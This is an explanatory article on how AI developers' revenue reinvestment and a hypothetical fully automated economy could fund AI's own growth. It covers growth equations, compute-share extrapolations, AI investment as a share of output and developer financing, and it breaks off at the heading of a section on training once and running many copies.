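# Reinvesting an AI developer's revenue and reinvesting the output of an automated economy

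## Two ways AI can pay for more AI

Developers train artificial intelligence (AI) models and run them for customers using computing power, or compute, from data centers full of specialized chips. More compute generally means better AI and more of it. Economists and AI researchers study two feedback loops through which AI could provide the resources for its own expansion. In the *revenue loop*, a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic sells AI services, spends the proceeds on compute, uses the compute to improve its AI, and sells more. In the *economy-wide loop*, AI and robots produce goods and services, including more chips, power plants, factories and robots, which supply more AI labor.

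The revenue loop is already running, but the economy-wide loop is hypothetical because production still depends on human workers almost everywhere. Growth compounds in both, but a developer needs money from outside customers and investors, while an automated economy would make its own inputs. Researchers disagree about how fast each loop can run and whether either can keep speeding up.

### A developer and its customers

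A hypothetical developer earns 100 a year in revenue from customers. It spends half on staff, electricity and other running costs, and half on chips, which count as investment because they will go on producing for years. The firm starts the year with chips worth 100 and loses a fifth of that stock each year to wear and obsolescence (depreciation). So it loses 20, adds 50 and ends the year with chips worth 130, which gives it 30% more capacity than it started with.

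That capacity earns nothing until someone pays to use it. If customers buy all of it at the old price, revenue rises to 130, the firm again spends half on chips, and the fleet grows by another 30%. If the firm has to cut prices to fill its data centers and revenue reaches only 110, it has 55 to spend, the larger fleet now loses 26 a year, and growth drops to 22%. If the firm instead uses some of the new chips to train a better model, and customers like it enough to pay 150, growth rises to 38%. Which of these happens depends on customers, even though the firm decides how many chips to order. Investors can loosen this constraint for a while by providing money ahead of sales, but they do so because they expect the sales to come.

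You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, call this the "compute feedback loop" and give figures for it. The combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If this revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, though You and Bye call this extrapolation very naive. It still points to an outer limit, because customers pay for AI out of incomes they earn in the rest of the economy, which grows by a few percent a year.

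### An economy that makes its own workers

An economy's gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services it produces in a year, whether people consume or invest them. Under *full automation*, machines can do every task that production needs, including physical tasks, at no more than the cost of human labor. A hypothetical fully automated economy has a GDP of 100 units, which it produces with a stock of 200 units of factories, power plants, chips and robots. People consume 50 units and invest the other 50 in the stock, while depreciation removes a tenth of the original stock, or 20 units. The stock therefore ends the year at 230 units and can produce 115 units the next year. If the same proportions hold each year, the economy grows by 15% a year and doubles about every five years.

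Here the 50 reinvested units are the factories, chips and robots themselves, so the loop does not depend on money from outsiders. The owners only have to prefer expansion to consumption. If they consumed nothing, the stock would grow by 80 units, or 40%, a year. That 40% is the economy's self-reproduction rate, the fastest it can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026) uses the older name, the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it.

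The arithmetic repeats because every input in this economy is *accumulable*. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the word for an input whose stock can be increased by reinvesting output. Machines have always been accumulable, but human workers are not, at least in modern economies, because reinvesting this year's output can't produce more skilled adults next year. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, describe AI labor as labor-like in production, because it performs tasks that would otherwise need a person, and capital-like in accumulation, because investors can build more of it and own it.

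### Why more machines have not been enough

Existing economies have also reinvested for centuries, without taking off in this way. The invented economy can show why if its production also needs human workers, whose number is fixed. It still has 200 units of machines and 100 of output, invests half its output and loses a tenth of its machines to wear. Capital (machines, buildings and equipment) earns roughly a third of income today. Under the standard textbook formula, that share implies that doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only about 26%, because a second machine helps a worker less than the first.

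With 400 units of machines, output is 126. Investment is 63 and depreciation is 40, so the stock grows by 23 a year, or less than 6%. With 800 units, output is only 159. Investment is then just over 79 and depreciation is 80, so all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines and growth has stopped. The textbook formula may even overstate how much extra machines add to output. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the growth literature, Trammell and Korinek (2023) interpret the evidence as showing that machines and workers substitute for each other no more easily than the formula assumes, and possibly less easily.

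Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives the same reason without the algebra: extra factories are useless without workers to staff them. Binder says this is why the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out capital.

Rich economies have still kept growing because better technology lets each worker do more. Trammell and Korinek put that improvement at around 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. The most influential model of this process, by the economist Robert Solow, treats growth in the workforce and technology as determined outside the model. Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that if nothing the economy produces can speed up those two inputs, the whole economy can only keep growing as fast as they allow. Steady growth in Solow's model therefore follows from the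 assumption that both inputs grow steadily.

### One equation for both loops

A single equation covers all of these cases:

dX/dt = aX^c

X is whatever is growing, such as a developer's compute or an economy's output, and dX/dt is the amount X gains per unit of time. The constant a sets the overall speed, and the exponent c measures how strongly the size of X feeds back into its growth. Dividing both sides by X gives the percentage growth rate, aX^(c−1). When c is 1, X drops out and the rate stays constant, which is *exponential growth*. When c is below 1, the rate falls as X grows. When c is above 1, the rate rises as X grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, which is *superexponential growth*.

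The table sets the first doubling at 24 months in each case. Every later doubling takes 2^(1−c) times as long as the one before it.

| | c = 0.5 (slowing) | c = 1 (exponential) | c = 1.5 (superexponential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2nd doubling | 34 months | 24 months | 17 months |
| 3rd doubling | 48 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 4th doubling | 68 months | 24 months | 8.5 months |
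| 5th doubling | 96 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| Time to grow 32-fold | 22.5 years | 10 years | 5.6 years |

In the invented economy with a fixed human workforce, investment rises only with the cube root of the capital stock, so c is one third, and depreciation eventually offsets all of it. In the automated economy, c is exactly 1. For c to exceed 1, something has to improve as the economy grows, and the usual candidate is technology. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit of every input, including technology, and produces one unit of output. Reinvesting that output doubles every input. Because the economy then has twice the inputs and uses each twice as productively, output rises to four units. Reinvesting those four units triples every input, from two units to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

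How fast an economy grows is separate from whether its growth is accelerating. In much of this literature, *explosive growth* means that world output grows by more than 30% a year, the threshold that Erdil and Besiroglu use. The automated economy that reinvests everything and grows by 40% a year exceeds that threshold, but its growth is not accelerating. If an economy's growth rose gradually from 2% to 4% a year, it would be accelerating but still far from explosive.

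### Why no real quantity follows the curve to the end

For c above 1 the equation has a peculiar solution. With X₀ as the starting value,

X(t) = [X₀^(1−c) − (c−1)at]^(−1/(c−1))

The bracket shrinks over time and reaches zero after 1/((c−1)g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. X therefore becomes infinite in a finite time. In the last column of the table, this happens after just under 82 months. The first five doublings take 67 months, and infinitely many more would have to fit into the remaining fourteen or so.

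In a famous 1960 forecast, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues took this solution literally. They fitted the equation to two thousand years of world population and, as Roodman (2020) recounts in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, projected an infinite population on Friday, November 13, 2026. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, but the fit was serious, and its projections held up fairly well for about three decades. When the day came last month, a little over 8 billion people were alive. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the population biologist Joel Cohen, who says the forecast failed because von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

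This shows how such a loop breaks. For most of history, more output fed more people, who produced more output and more ideas, so labor could be accumulated through births. Then richer societies stopped turning extra output into extra children, and c fell. Full automation would in effect restore the link between output and labor, because factories could turn extra output into more machines that do the work.

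Even when every link in a loop works, resources can run short, and each trip around the loop takes time because somebody has to build the chip plant, train the model and ship the robot. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if this time, which he calls the generation time, shrinks rapidly toward zero. The time needed to build chip plants and power stations will not shrink that way. An infinity in the equations is best read as a sign that some limit has been left out and takes over first. Ord still thinks such equations can be useful, since a curve that fails near its end may describe a very large increase well before then.

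Ord also points out that superexponential growth can continue forever without X becoming infinite. This happens if the growth rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of X, which grows more slowly than any power of X. Trammell and Korinek find a path of this kind under full automation when technology improves at a constant rate. Setting c above 1 gives the simplest and most extreme form of acceleration, in which X reaches infinity at a finite date.

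### What keeps c above 1, and for how long?

The exponent c can change as circumstances do. In the revenue loop, it depends on how customers respond to more and better AI. In the economy-wide loop, it depends on whether technology keeps improving as output grows and whether production still needs some input that nobody can accumulate. The question for each loop is what could keep c above 1, and for how long.

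The loops may also connect, since an automated economy would have to start with money from the present one. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* (2026) models investors who divert part of today's output into a fully automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. In the model, a larger initial investment makes the takeoff happen sooner but doesn't change the eventual growth rate. Edhan and Hellman call the point at which automation can finance itself "automation breakaway". Until then, it still draws on the savings of workers, whose wages it may be reducing. The *handover* is the period in which AI growth shifts from depending mainly on outside customers and investors to depending mainly on the reinvested output of automated production.

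You and Bye set out the case that the revenue loop will slow as products mature, adoption saturates and developers end up growing like older technology giants. The opposing view is that a single developer could accelerate long before machines run the wider economy by handing AI research to AI, a feedback loop that Ord's paper examines. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that growth across the whole economy would probably keep accelerating once AI can stand in for workers generally, because extra output would then buy both more labor and better technology. Binder calculates that, even with technology frozen, an automated economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, a very fast but constant growth rate. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect *weak links*, essential production tasks that improve slowly, to restrain any explosion in growth. *Can advanced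 AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes an island economy where machines could make 10,000 units a year, but their owners want only 200 and the displaced workers have nothing to spend.

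## The case that a developer's revenue loop must slow

A developer's growth depends on how much extra revenue it earns from each addition to its computing power. The case for a slowdown is that customers tend to pay less for each further unit of the same service, and that the size of their economy ultimately limits the developer's revenue.

### The developer's growth equation

The following model is this reference's own simplification. A developer has a stock of compute C, counted in chips of a standard quality. Its yearly revenue is

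R = bC^e

where b sets the scale and e is the *revenue elasticity of compute*, the percentage by which revenue rises when compute rises by 1%. The developer spends a share s of its revenue on new chips at a price p each, so it buys sR/p chips a year. It loses a fraction d of its stock each year to depreciation. The stock therefore changes by

dC/dt = sbC^e/p − dC

and dividing by C gives the growth rate:

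g = (sb/p)C^(e−1) − d

If s, b, p and d stay fixed, e has the same role as the exponent c in the general equation for both loops, so growth accelerates only while e is above 1. When e is below 1, growth slows until the developer's purchases only replace worn-out chips.

The table shows later growth rates for the previous section's hypothetical developer, which started out growing by 30% a year.

| Compute stock | e = 0.8 | e = 1 | e = 1.2 |
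|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% a year | 30% a year | 30% a year |
| 10 times larger | 12% a year | 30% a year | 59% a year |
| 100 times larger | 0% a year | 30% a year | 106% a year |

The developer that stops growing and the one that doubles every year differ less than they might seem to. When they double their compute, the first earns 74% more and the second 130% more.

Growth can speed up for a while if s rises or p falls. But s can't stay above 1 unless somebody other than customers pays, and at Anthropic it has been falling. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that the company spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and 55% of its revenue a year later.

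Cheaper computing power helps more reliably. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, estimates that a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year. A developer in a hurry may still pay more because it has to outbid others for limited supply. Hourly chip rental prices rose by around 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes Anthropic's return to a loss in the third quarter to compute it bought at short notice.

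Steadily cheaper chips also lower the dividing line for e. If revenue per chip holds up as chips get cheaper, each dollar of revenue buys more growth, and a developer can accelerate with e somewhat below 1. For a developer that quadruples its compute every year, with chips improving at the rate Epoch AI gives, the line is at about 0.8. OpenAI seems to have been close to it. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its finance chief, Friar (2026), reports that revenue grew tenfold between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold over the same period, which gives an elasticity of 0.8. This is only a rough guide, since revenue also pays for compute and the two would rise together even if extra compute added little to sales.

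### Why more of the same sells for less

If a developer adds capacity but offers the same service, e is 1 only while customers are queuing to buy at the old price. Friar believes OpenAI was in this position and would have grown faster with more compute. Once the queue is gone, the developer must cut its price to fill the new capacity. If a 29% cut doubles sales, revenue rises by 41% and e is 0.5. With a fixed set of customers, selling more of the same service cannot raise e above 1.

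That takes better AI, which customers pay more for or use for work that earlier models couldn't do. You and Bye divide revenue growth into progress (better models) and diffusion (more people adopting existing models). Diffusion usually slows after a few years. They suggest that the coding agents of late 2025 crossed a threshold of usefulness and opened a new market, as ChatGPT had done three years earlier. An unknown number of such thresholds may lie ahead, and each could start its own wave of adoption and keep e high.

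To keep growing at the same rate, a developer has to find a larger new market each year. A firm that triples its revenue in a year needs new sales worth twice the previous year's revenue. That means another $200 billion for a firm with $100 billion of revenue, and another $2 trillion for a firm with $1 trillion. A product that brings in $200 billion would provide all the growth the smaller firm needs, but only a tenth of what the larger one needs.

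### When customers run out of money

Even a developer that kept finding larger markets would eventually reach a limit, because customers will spend only some fraction of their incomes on its products. Once the developer reaches that fraction, its revenue can grow only as fast as the economy. More compute then brings in no extra revenue, so e is effectively zero. The chip budget also grows at the economy's rate, and each dollar buys more compute as chips get cheaper, so compute grows at roughly the economy's growth rate plus the rate at which chip prices fall.

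In a hypothetical world economy of $100 trillion that grows by 3% a year, a developer has revenue of $100 billion and triples it every year. Its customers will spend at most 5% of world output on its services. The developer reaches that ceiling, by then a little over $5 trillion, after about three years and eight months. Until then, its chip budget triples each year and each dollar buys 30% more computing power than the year before, so its yearly purchases of compute multiply by 3.9. Afterwards, the budget grows by only 3% a year, so the purchases multiply by 1.34. Their doubling time rises from six months to almost two and a half years.

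Growth in the stock of compute slows more gradually, because the new purchases are large compared with the chips the developer already owns. If a fifth of the stock wears out each year, its growth falls from 290% a year to 86% in the first year after revenue hits the ceiling, then to 56%, 45% and 40%, eventually approaching 34%. Even 34% a year is fast by the standards of most industries.

The 5% figure is arbitrary, but the result doesn't depend much on it. If customers were willing to spend 10% of world output, the developer would reach the ceiling less than eight months later. A ceiling based on total wages, which is the natural one if employers buy AI to replace workers, would change the date by only months or a few years.

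Faster economic growth would make a large difference. If world output grew by 30% a year, the developer's purchases of compute could go on growing by 69% a year. AI that makes the developer's customers richer raises their budgets, but the developer would then be growing because the whole economy was growing, which it could not bring about just by reinvesting its own sales.

### Six years at the current pace

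The six-year extrapolation by You and Bye, who write for Epoch AI, starts from the $105 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) equates $1 trillion with 0.9% of world output, so world output is about $111 trillion. The table shows how long the two developers' combined revenue would take to reach a given share of world output if that output stayed at this level.

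| Revenue each year | 1% of world output | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| Doubles | 3.4 years | 6.7 years | 10 years |
| Grows by half | 5.8 years | 11.5 years | 17 years |

The last column compares sizes and isn't meant as a possible outcome. A developer's revenue also includes sales to other businesses, which GDP leaves out to avoid counting the same value twice. The middle column is more informative. If the present trend continues, two companies will have revenue equal to a tenth of the world's output by the end of 2030, and it is hard to see how the rest of the economy could resemble today's. You and Bye conclude that within six years either revenue growth will slow or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy.

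Revenue growth could slow long before revenue reaches any ceiling. According to You and Bye, growth in a maturing industry might fade from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50% and then to 20–30%. If each stage lasted one year, combined revenue after four years would be about $1.2 trillion, only around 1% of world output, and growth would already have fallen to ordinary levels.

### Two developers and the world's chips

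Epoch AI's second calculation is about chips. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power each year through 2025, while the world's total tripled. It could outpace the total because most of the world's AI chips were used for other things, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on social media, or running smaller developers' models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and their compute quadruples each year while the total triples, their share rises by a third each year.

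| Years from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

The share passes 80% shortly before the end of the fifth year and would pass 100% about nine months later, which is impossible. Even before then, in the fifth year, everyone else's compute combined could grow by only 28%, after more than doubling in each of the first three years. Other developers also want more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together have somewhat under half of the world's compute. If they started from 45% and all quadrupled every year, they would use up the rest in less than three years.

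Epoch AI calls the calculation naive, and its inputs are uncertain. The trend in OpenAI's compute growth covers a short period, and the company's plans for 2027 imply somewhat slower growth in data center capacity. Long contracts tie up much of the compute that other companies use, so taking it over could be slow and expensive. These points mostly suggest that the two developers' growth would slow sooner than the calculation implies.

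Once AI developers can no longer gain a larger share of the world's compute, they can quadruple their compute each year only if the world's total also quadruples. With chips improving by 30% a year, spending on chips and data centers would have to grow by a factor of 4/1.3, or about 3.1, each year. Epoch AI more cautiously says that spending would have to more than double. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, yearly spending would reach $8 trillion in 2030 if it doubled each year, or $29 trillion, about a quarter of everything the world now produces, if it grew by a factor of 3.1. People would have to give up consumption and other investment on that scale, or the economy would have to become much larger. Epoch AI therefore concludes that compute can keep growing at this pace only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

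On this view, AI progress would continue even if a developer's budget stopped growing. The stock of chips can still grow for years, newer chips will be better, and developers can train new models on the compute they have.

### How much of output already goes into AI

Estimates of AI investment as a share of output differ mainly in what spending they include. Goldman Sachs starts with the capital spending of the largest cloud companies, adds spending by other firms in the United States and abroad, and subtracts what the cloud companies were already spending in 2022. It then assigns the investment to the country where it takes place. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) divides the worldwide capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle by US GDP. Its ratio is higher than Goldman's because it includes data centers abroad and spending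 unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) uses analysts' consensus forecasts for the large cloud companies.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI investment, share of world output (Goldman Sachs) | – | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| AI investment in the US, share of US output (Goldman Sachs) | – | 1.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
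| Five firms' worldwide spending, relative to US output (Wachter and Wachter) | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% | – |
| Large cloud companies' spending, relative to US output (Slok) | 1.4% | – | about 3% | about 3% |

The newest company plans fit these estimates. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up the plans that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX gave in late October and gets as much as $828 billion for 2026, about 2.6% of US output or 0.7% of the world's. Spending picked up during the year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, finds that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

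Forecasters already expect capital spending to grow more slowly. According to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, the research firm TrendForce expects capital spending by nine large cloud providers to rise by 106% in 2026 and by 60% in 2027. In the consensus forecast that Slok cites, spending stays at about 3% of GDP from 2027 to 2029, so after 2027 it would grow only as fast as the economy. That would be consistent with a limit set by the wider economy, although Goldman Sachs' own strategists think the consensus for 2027 is too low.

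Judging by past booms, AI investment has some room to grow from today's level. Slok estimates that the telecom buildout peaked at 1.2% of US GDP in 2000 and the housing boom at 6.6% in 2005. Goldman Sachs puts the peaks of investment in earlier general-purpose technologies at 2–5%. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects the US buildout to average 3.6% of GDP over 2025–2032, which by his estimate would make it larger relative to the economy than the canal, railroad, electrification or highway booms.

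Repeated doubling would soon use up that room. Wachter and Wachter estimate that their five firms' spending in 2027 will equal 19% of all private fixed investment in the United States, which includes houses, factories and machinery. If that spending doubled every year afterward, by 2030 it would exceed today's total. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) cites Goldman Sachs economists who find that AI investment is already displacing some other technology spending and construction, and raising companies' borrowing costs. They find the effect smaller than one might expect, but AI investment is still only about a tenth of US business investment.

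### Can investors pay instead?

Investors can give developers money before customers do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's stock market prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. This funding lets s go above 1 in the growth equation, and it can keep compute growing after revenue has slowed.

Outside investment can't keep a developer's chip budget growing at the present pace for long. Suppose the hypothetical developer has reached its ceiling of about $5 trillion in annual revenue and spends half of that on chips. To triple the chip budget the next year, investors would have to put in $5 trillion, a full year of the developer's revenue. Tripling it again would take $20 trillion from investors the year after, and a third tripling would take $65 trillion, or thirteen years of revenue. By then the chip budget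 would be more than half of world output.

Investors would also have less reason to invest, because they expect to get their money back from the same customers. Suppose the claims they are willing to hold on a developer total twice its yearly revenue. When revenue rises from 100 to 300, they can put in another 400, which is more than the developer earned from customers that year. When revenue rises from 1,000 to 1,030, they put in only 60, while an 8% return on the 2,000 they already hold costs the developer 160. Outside money therefore adds to growth while revenue is rising fast but takes money out of the firm once growth slows, which delays the limit and makes the eventual slowdown sharper.

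Actual financing agreements contain this dependence on customers. Google has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion more, but Zinner reports that access depends partly on revenue targets and that Google can defer the money tied to them. Friar says of OpenAI's spending that "capital is committed in tranches against real demand signals". Epoch AI predicted this behavior in an earlier analysis of why compute growth would slow. Because the returns are so uncertain, investors prefer to expand the buildout in steps and see the results of each step before paying for the next, and those results take longer to arrive as projects get bigger and take longer to build.

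Anthropic has promised Microsoft, Google and Amazon minimum payments that it owes even if it uses less compute than planned, but its own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the company's obligations, most of them for compute, fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. Rijo gives third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized. Without further growth, these obligations would slightly exceed Anthropic's revenue. The company could cover the gap from its cash for some time, and it can cancel some of the contracts early, but the commitments make sense only if sales keep rising quickly.

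The cloud companies that buy most of the chips are in a similar position on a larger scale. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the capital spending of the five largest to exceed their combined cash flow from operations in 2026 for the first time. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five used more cash than they generated in the third quarter. The cloud companies are filling the gap with bonds, leases and separate companies that borrow to build data centers and rent them out. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that these arrangements raise more money and spread the risk but do not remove it, because repayment still depends on uncertain demand for AI. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, likewise concludes that the boom can last only if AI firms meet high earnings expectations.

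Investors may expect that demand to come from a much larger economy. Wachter and Wachter assume that firms invest only when they expect to at least break even, and work backwards from company spending to the beliefs that would justify it. The spending planned through 2027 makes sense if the AI sector's productivity rises by a factor of about 2.7. Industry forecasts for later years make sense only if further jumps of the same size are possible. In these scenarios, AI makes up between 8% and 39% of the economy by 2030, and GDP grows by an extra 5 to 58 percentage points in total. Customers' budgets would be little larger than otherwise at the low end, but at the high end their incomes would come from an economy that had grown by more than half, and investors who lent far ahead of revenue would get their money back.

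## The case that one developer can accelerate before the economy is automated

OpenAI and Anthropic together earn a little over a tenth of one percent of world output, so any ceiling on customers' spending is still far off. Before spending gets near it, a developer could go through a long period in which each doubling of its compute more than doubles its revenue. This seems possible because revenue growth has sped up even at large scale, more capable models have opened new markets, and a developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as its chips allow.

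### Growth at large scale

Anthropic's revenue grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, although companies usually grow more slowly as they get bigger. It rose ninefold from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024, then twelvefold to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to the figures that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, takes from the company's stock market prospectus. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI was larger than Anthropic until this spring. The two companies' combined run-rate revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, according to You and Bye.

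| Run-rate revenue, $ billion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| End of 2025 | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| End of March 2026 | 30 | 24 | 54 |
| End of July 2026 | 65 | 40 | 105 |
| End of September 2026 | 71 | 50 | 121 |
| End of October 2026 | 81 | 50 | 131 |

Anthropic's figures for 2025 and July 2026 come from You and Bye. Willison (2026) quotes the company's early April announcement that its revenue run rate had passed $30 billion. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, takes the October figure from the company's latest filing and calculates that the rate was about $71 billion a month earlier. For OpenAI, KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* covers 2025 and September 2026. Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI* covers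 the spring, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) covers the summer. The newest figure comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), which reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

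The next table shows the multiple that growth in each interval would produce over a full year. The multiples for short intervals are rough, because the companies round their figures and OpenAI's $40 billion figure is from mid-August.

| Growth at an annual pace | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9× | 3.3× | 4.1× |
| January–March 2026 | about 120× | 2.1× | 12× |
| April–July 2026 | 10× | 4.6× | 7.4× |
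| August–September 2026 | 1.7× | 3.8× | 2.3× |
| October 2026 | 4.9× | 1.0× | 2.6× |

Combined growth sped up sharply in early 2026, slowed through the spring and summer, and has since been below its 2025 pace. Anthropic's jump was mostly over by early summer. Willison quotes Anthropic's statement that it passed $47 billion during May. From then until the end of July, it grew at a pace of four- to sixfold a year.

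A few slow months are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, though. In February 2026, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic might be slowing down, since its annual growth had dropped from tenfold to sevenfold after July 2025. Anthropic was then in the middle of its fastest quarter of growth. Over the first ten months of 2026, the two developers' combined revenue grew at a rate of sixfold a year, from a base four times as large as a year earlier.

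### How much of the acceleration is real?

The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI also grew faster during Anthropic's early gains, so those gains did not come only at OpenAI's expense. In the autumn, the two companies seem to have been competing more for the same customers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) links OpenAI's strong third quarter to new models and aggressive price cuts, at a time when Anthropic's growth had slowed. In October, Anthropic's growth sped up again and OpenAI's stalled, while their combined growth rate hardly changed.

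Revenue from a customer who switches from a rival buys as many chips as the same revenue from a new customer. A single developer can therefore accelerate for a time by taking market share, but only until it has won all its rivals' customers. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August. OpenAI and Anthropic already had about half of that, so winning the rest would only double their combined revenue.

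Run-rate figures also need care because one strong month can raise them quickly. Ehsan explains that to calculate its run rate, Anthropic adds 13 times its usage fees from the past 28 days to 12 times its monthly subscription revenue. Still, the run rates fit the accounts reasonably well. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized, which is between the run rates for the end of July and the end of September.

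Comparing the two companies is harder. When a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of revenue from partner-hosted products, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that this difference in accounting is why both $50 billion and $70 billion circulated as OpenAI's run rate for September. Comparing the larger number with August's $40 billion gives growth of 75% in a few weeks, but the like-for-like figure was about 25%. The difference in accounting affects growth rates less than revenue levels, but it can distort growth rates if the share of sales that goes through partners changes.

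Part of the combined acceleration also comes from the faster-growing company making up more of the total. If each company had repeated its 2025 growth in 2026, Anthropic would end the year at $81 billion and OpenAI at $67 billion, for a total of $148 billion. Together they would have grown fivefold, up from fourfold in 2025, even though neither had sped up. If the pace since July continues, the actual total at the end of December will be about $152 billion, and the faster growth early in the year and the slowdown since will have almost cancelled out.

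### New capabilities and new markets

The spurt could still be the start of a longer period of fast growth. Diffusion, the spread of existing models to more users, follows an S-curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. If each step in capability starts a new S-curve before the previous one flattens, a developer's revenue can keep growing fast for much longer than sales of a single product would.

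OpenAI's early history, as You and Bye describe it, fits this pattern. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and the more capable GPT-4 then raised the company's annualized revenue more than tenfold, to $1 billion in 2023, and growth slowed to threefold in 2024. The next wave came from coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with little supervision. Anthropic opened its agent, Claude Code, to the public in May 2025. By February 2026, Claude Code's annualized revenue was over $2.5 billion, having more than doubled since the start of the year.

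The number of weekly Claude Code users doubled over the same few weeks, so most of the new revenue came from more people using the product rather than from each user paying more. This is diffusion by You and Bye's distinction, although progress had only recently made the product worth buying. The number of customers spending over $1 million a year also grew. Anthropic counted a dozen in early 2024 and more than 500 in February 2026. Neowin reports more than 1,000 in April, and EconoTimes more than 1,900 by the end of September.

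Revenue lags behind what models can already do because adoption takes time. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving now. They also think that if the two developers' combined revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if progress stops then.

A series of new markets accelerates a developer's revenue growth only if the markets arrive closer together or become proportionally larger. If each one multiplies revenue by ten and a new one arrives every three years, revenue grows by an average factor of 2.2 a year indefinitely, which is exponential growth at a constant rate. ChatGPT and the coding agents arrived about three years apart, but we can't tell from one gap whether the gaps are shrinking. You and Bye name agents that can carry out large projects and AI that automates office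 work well beyond coding as two possible next steps.

The revenue record fits a single steep adoption curve about as well as it fits the start of a series of them. If a large business grows threefold a year and a small product within it grows tenfold, total growth speeds up until the product dominates, then slows as the product's market fills. A few quarters of data would look the same either way. Anthropic warns investors that growth will slow, possibly sharply. Sources quoted by KSL nevertheless expected its revenue to reach $100 billion by the end of the year, which would require growth of about 3.5-fold a year from October's level.

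### Train once, run many times

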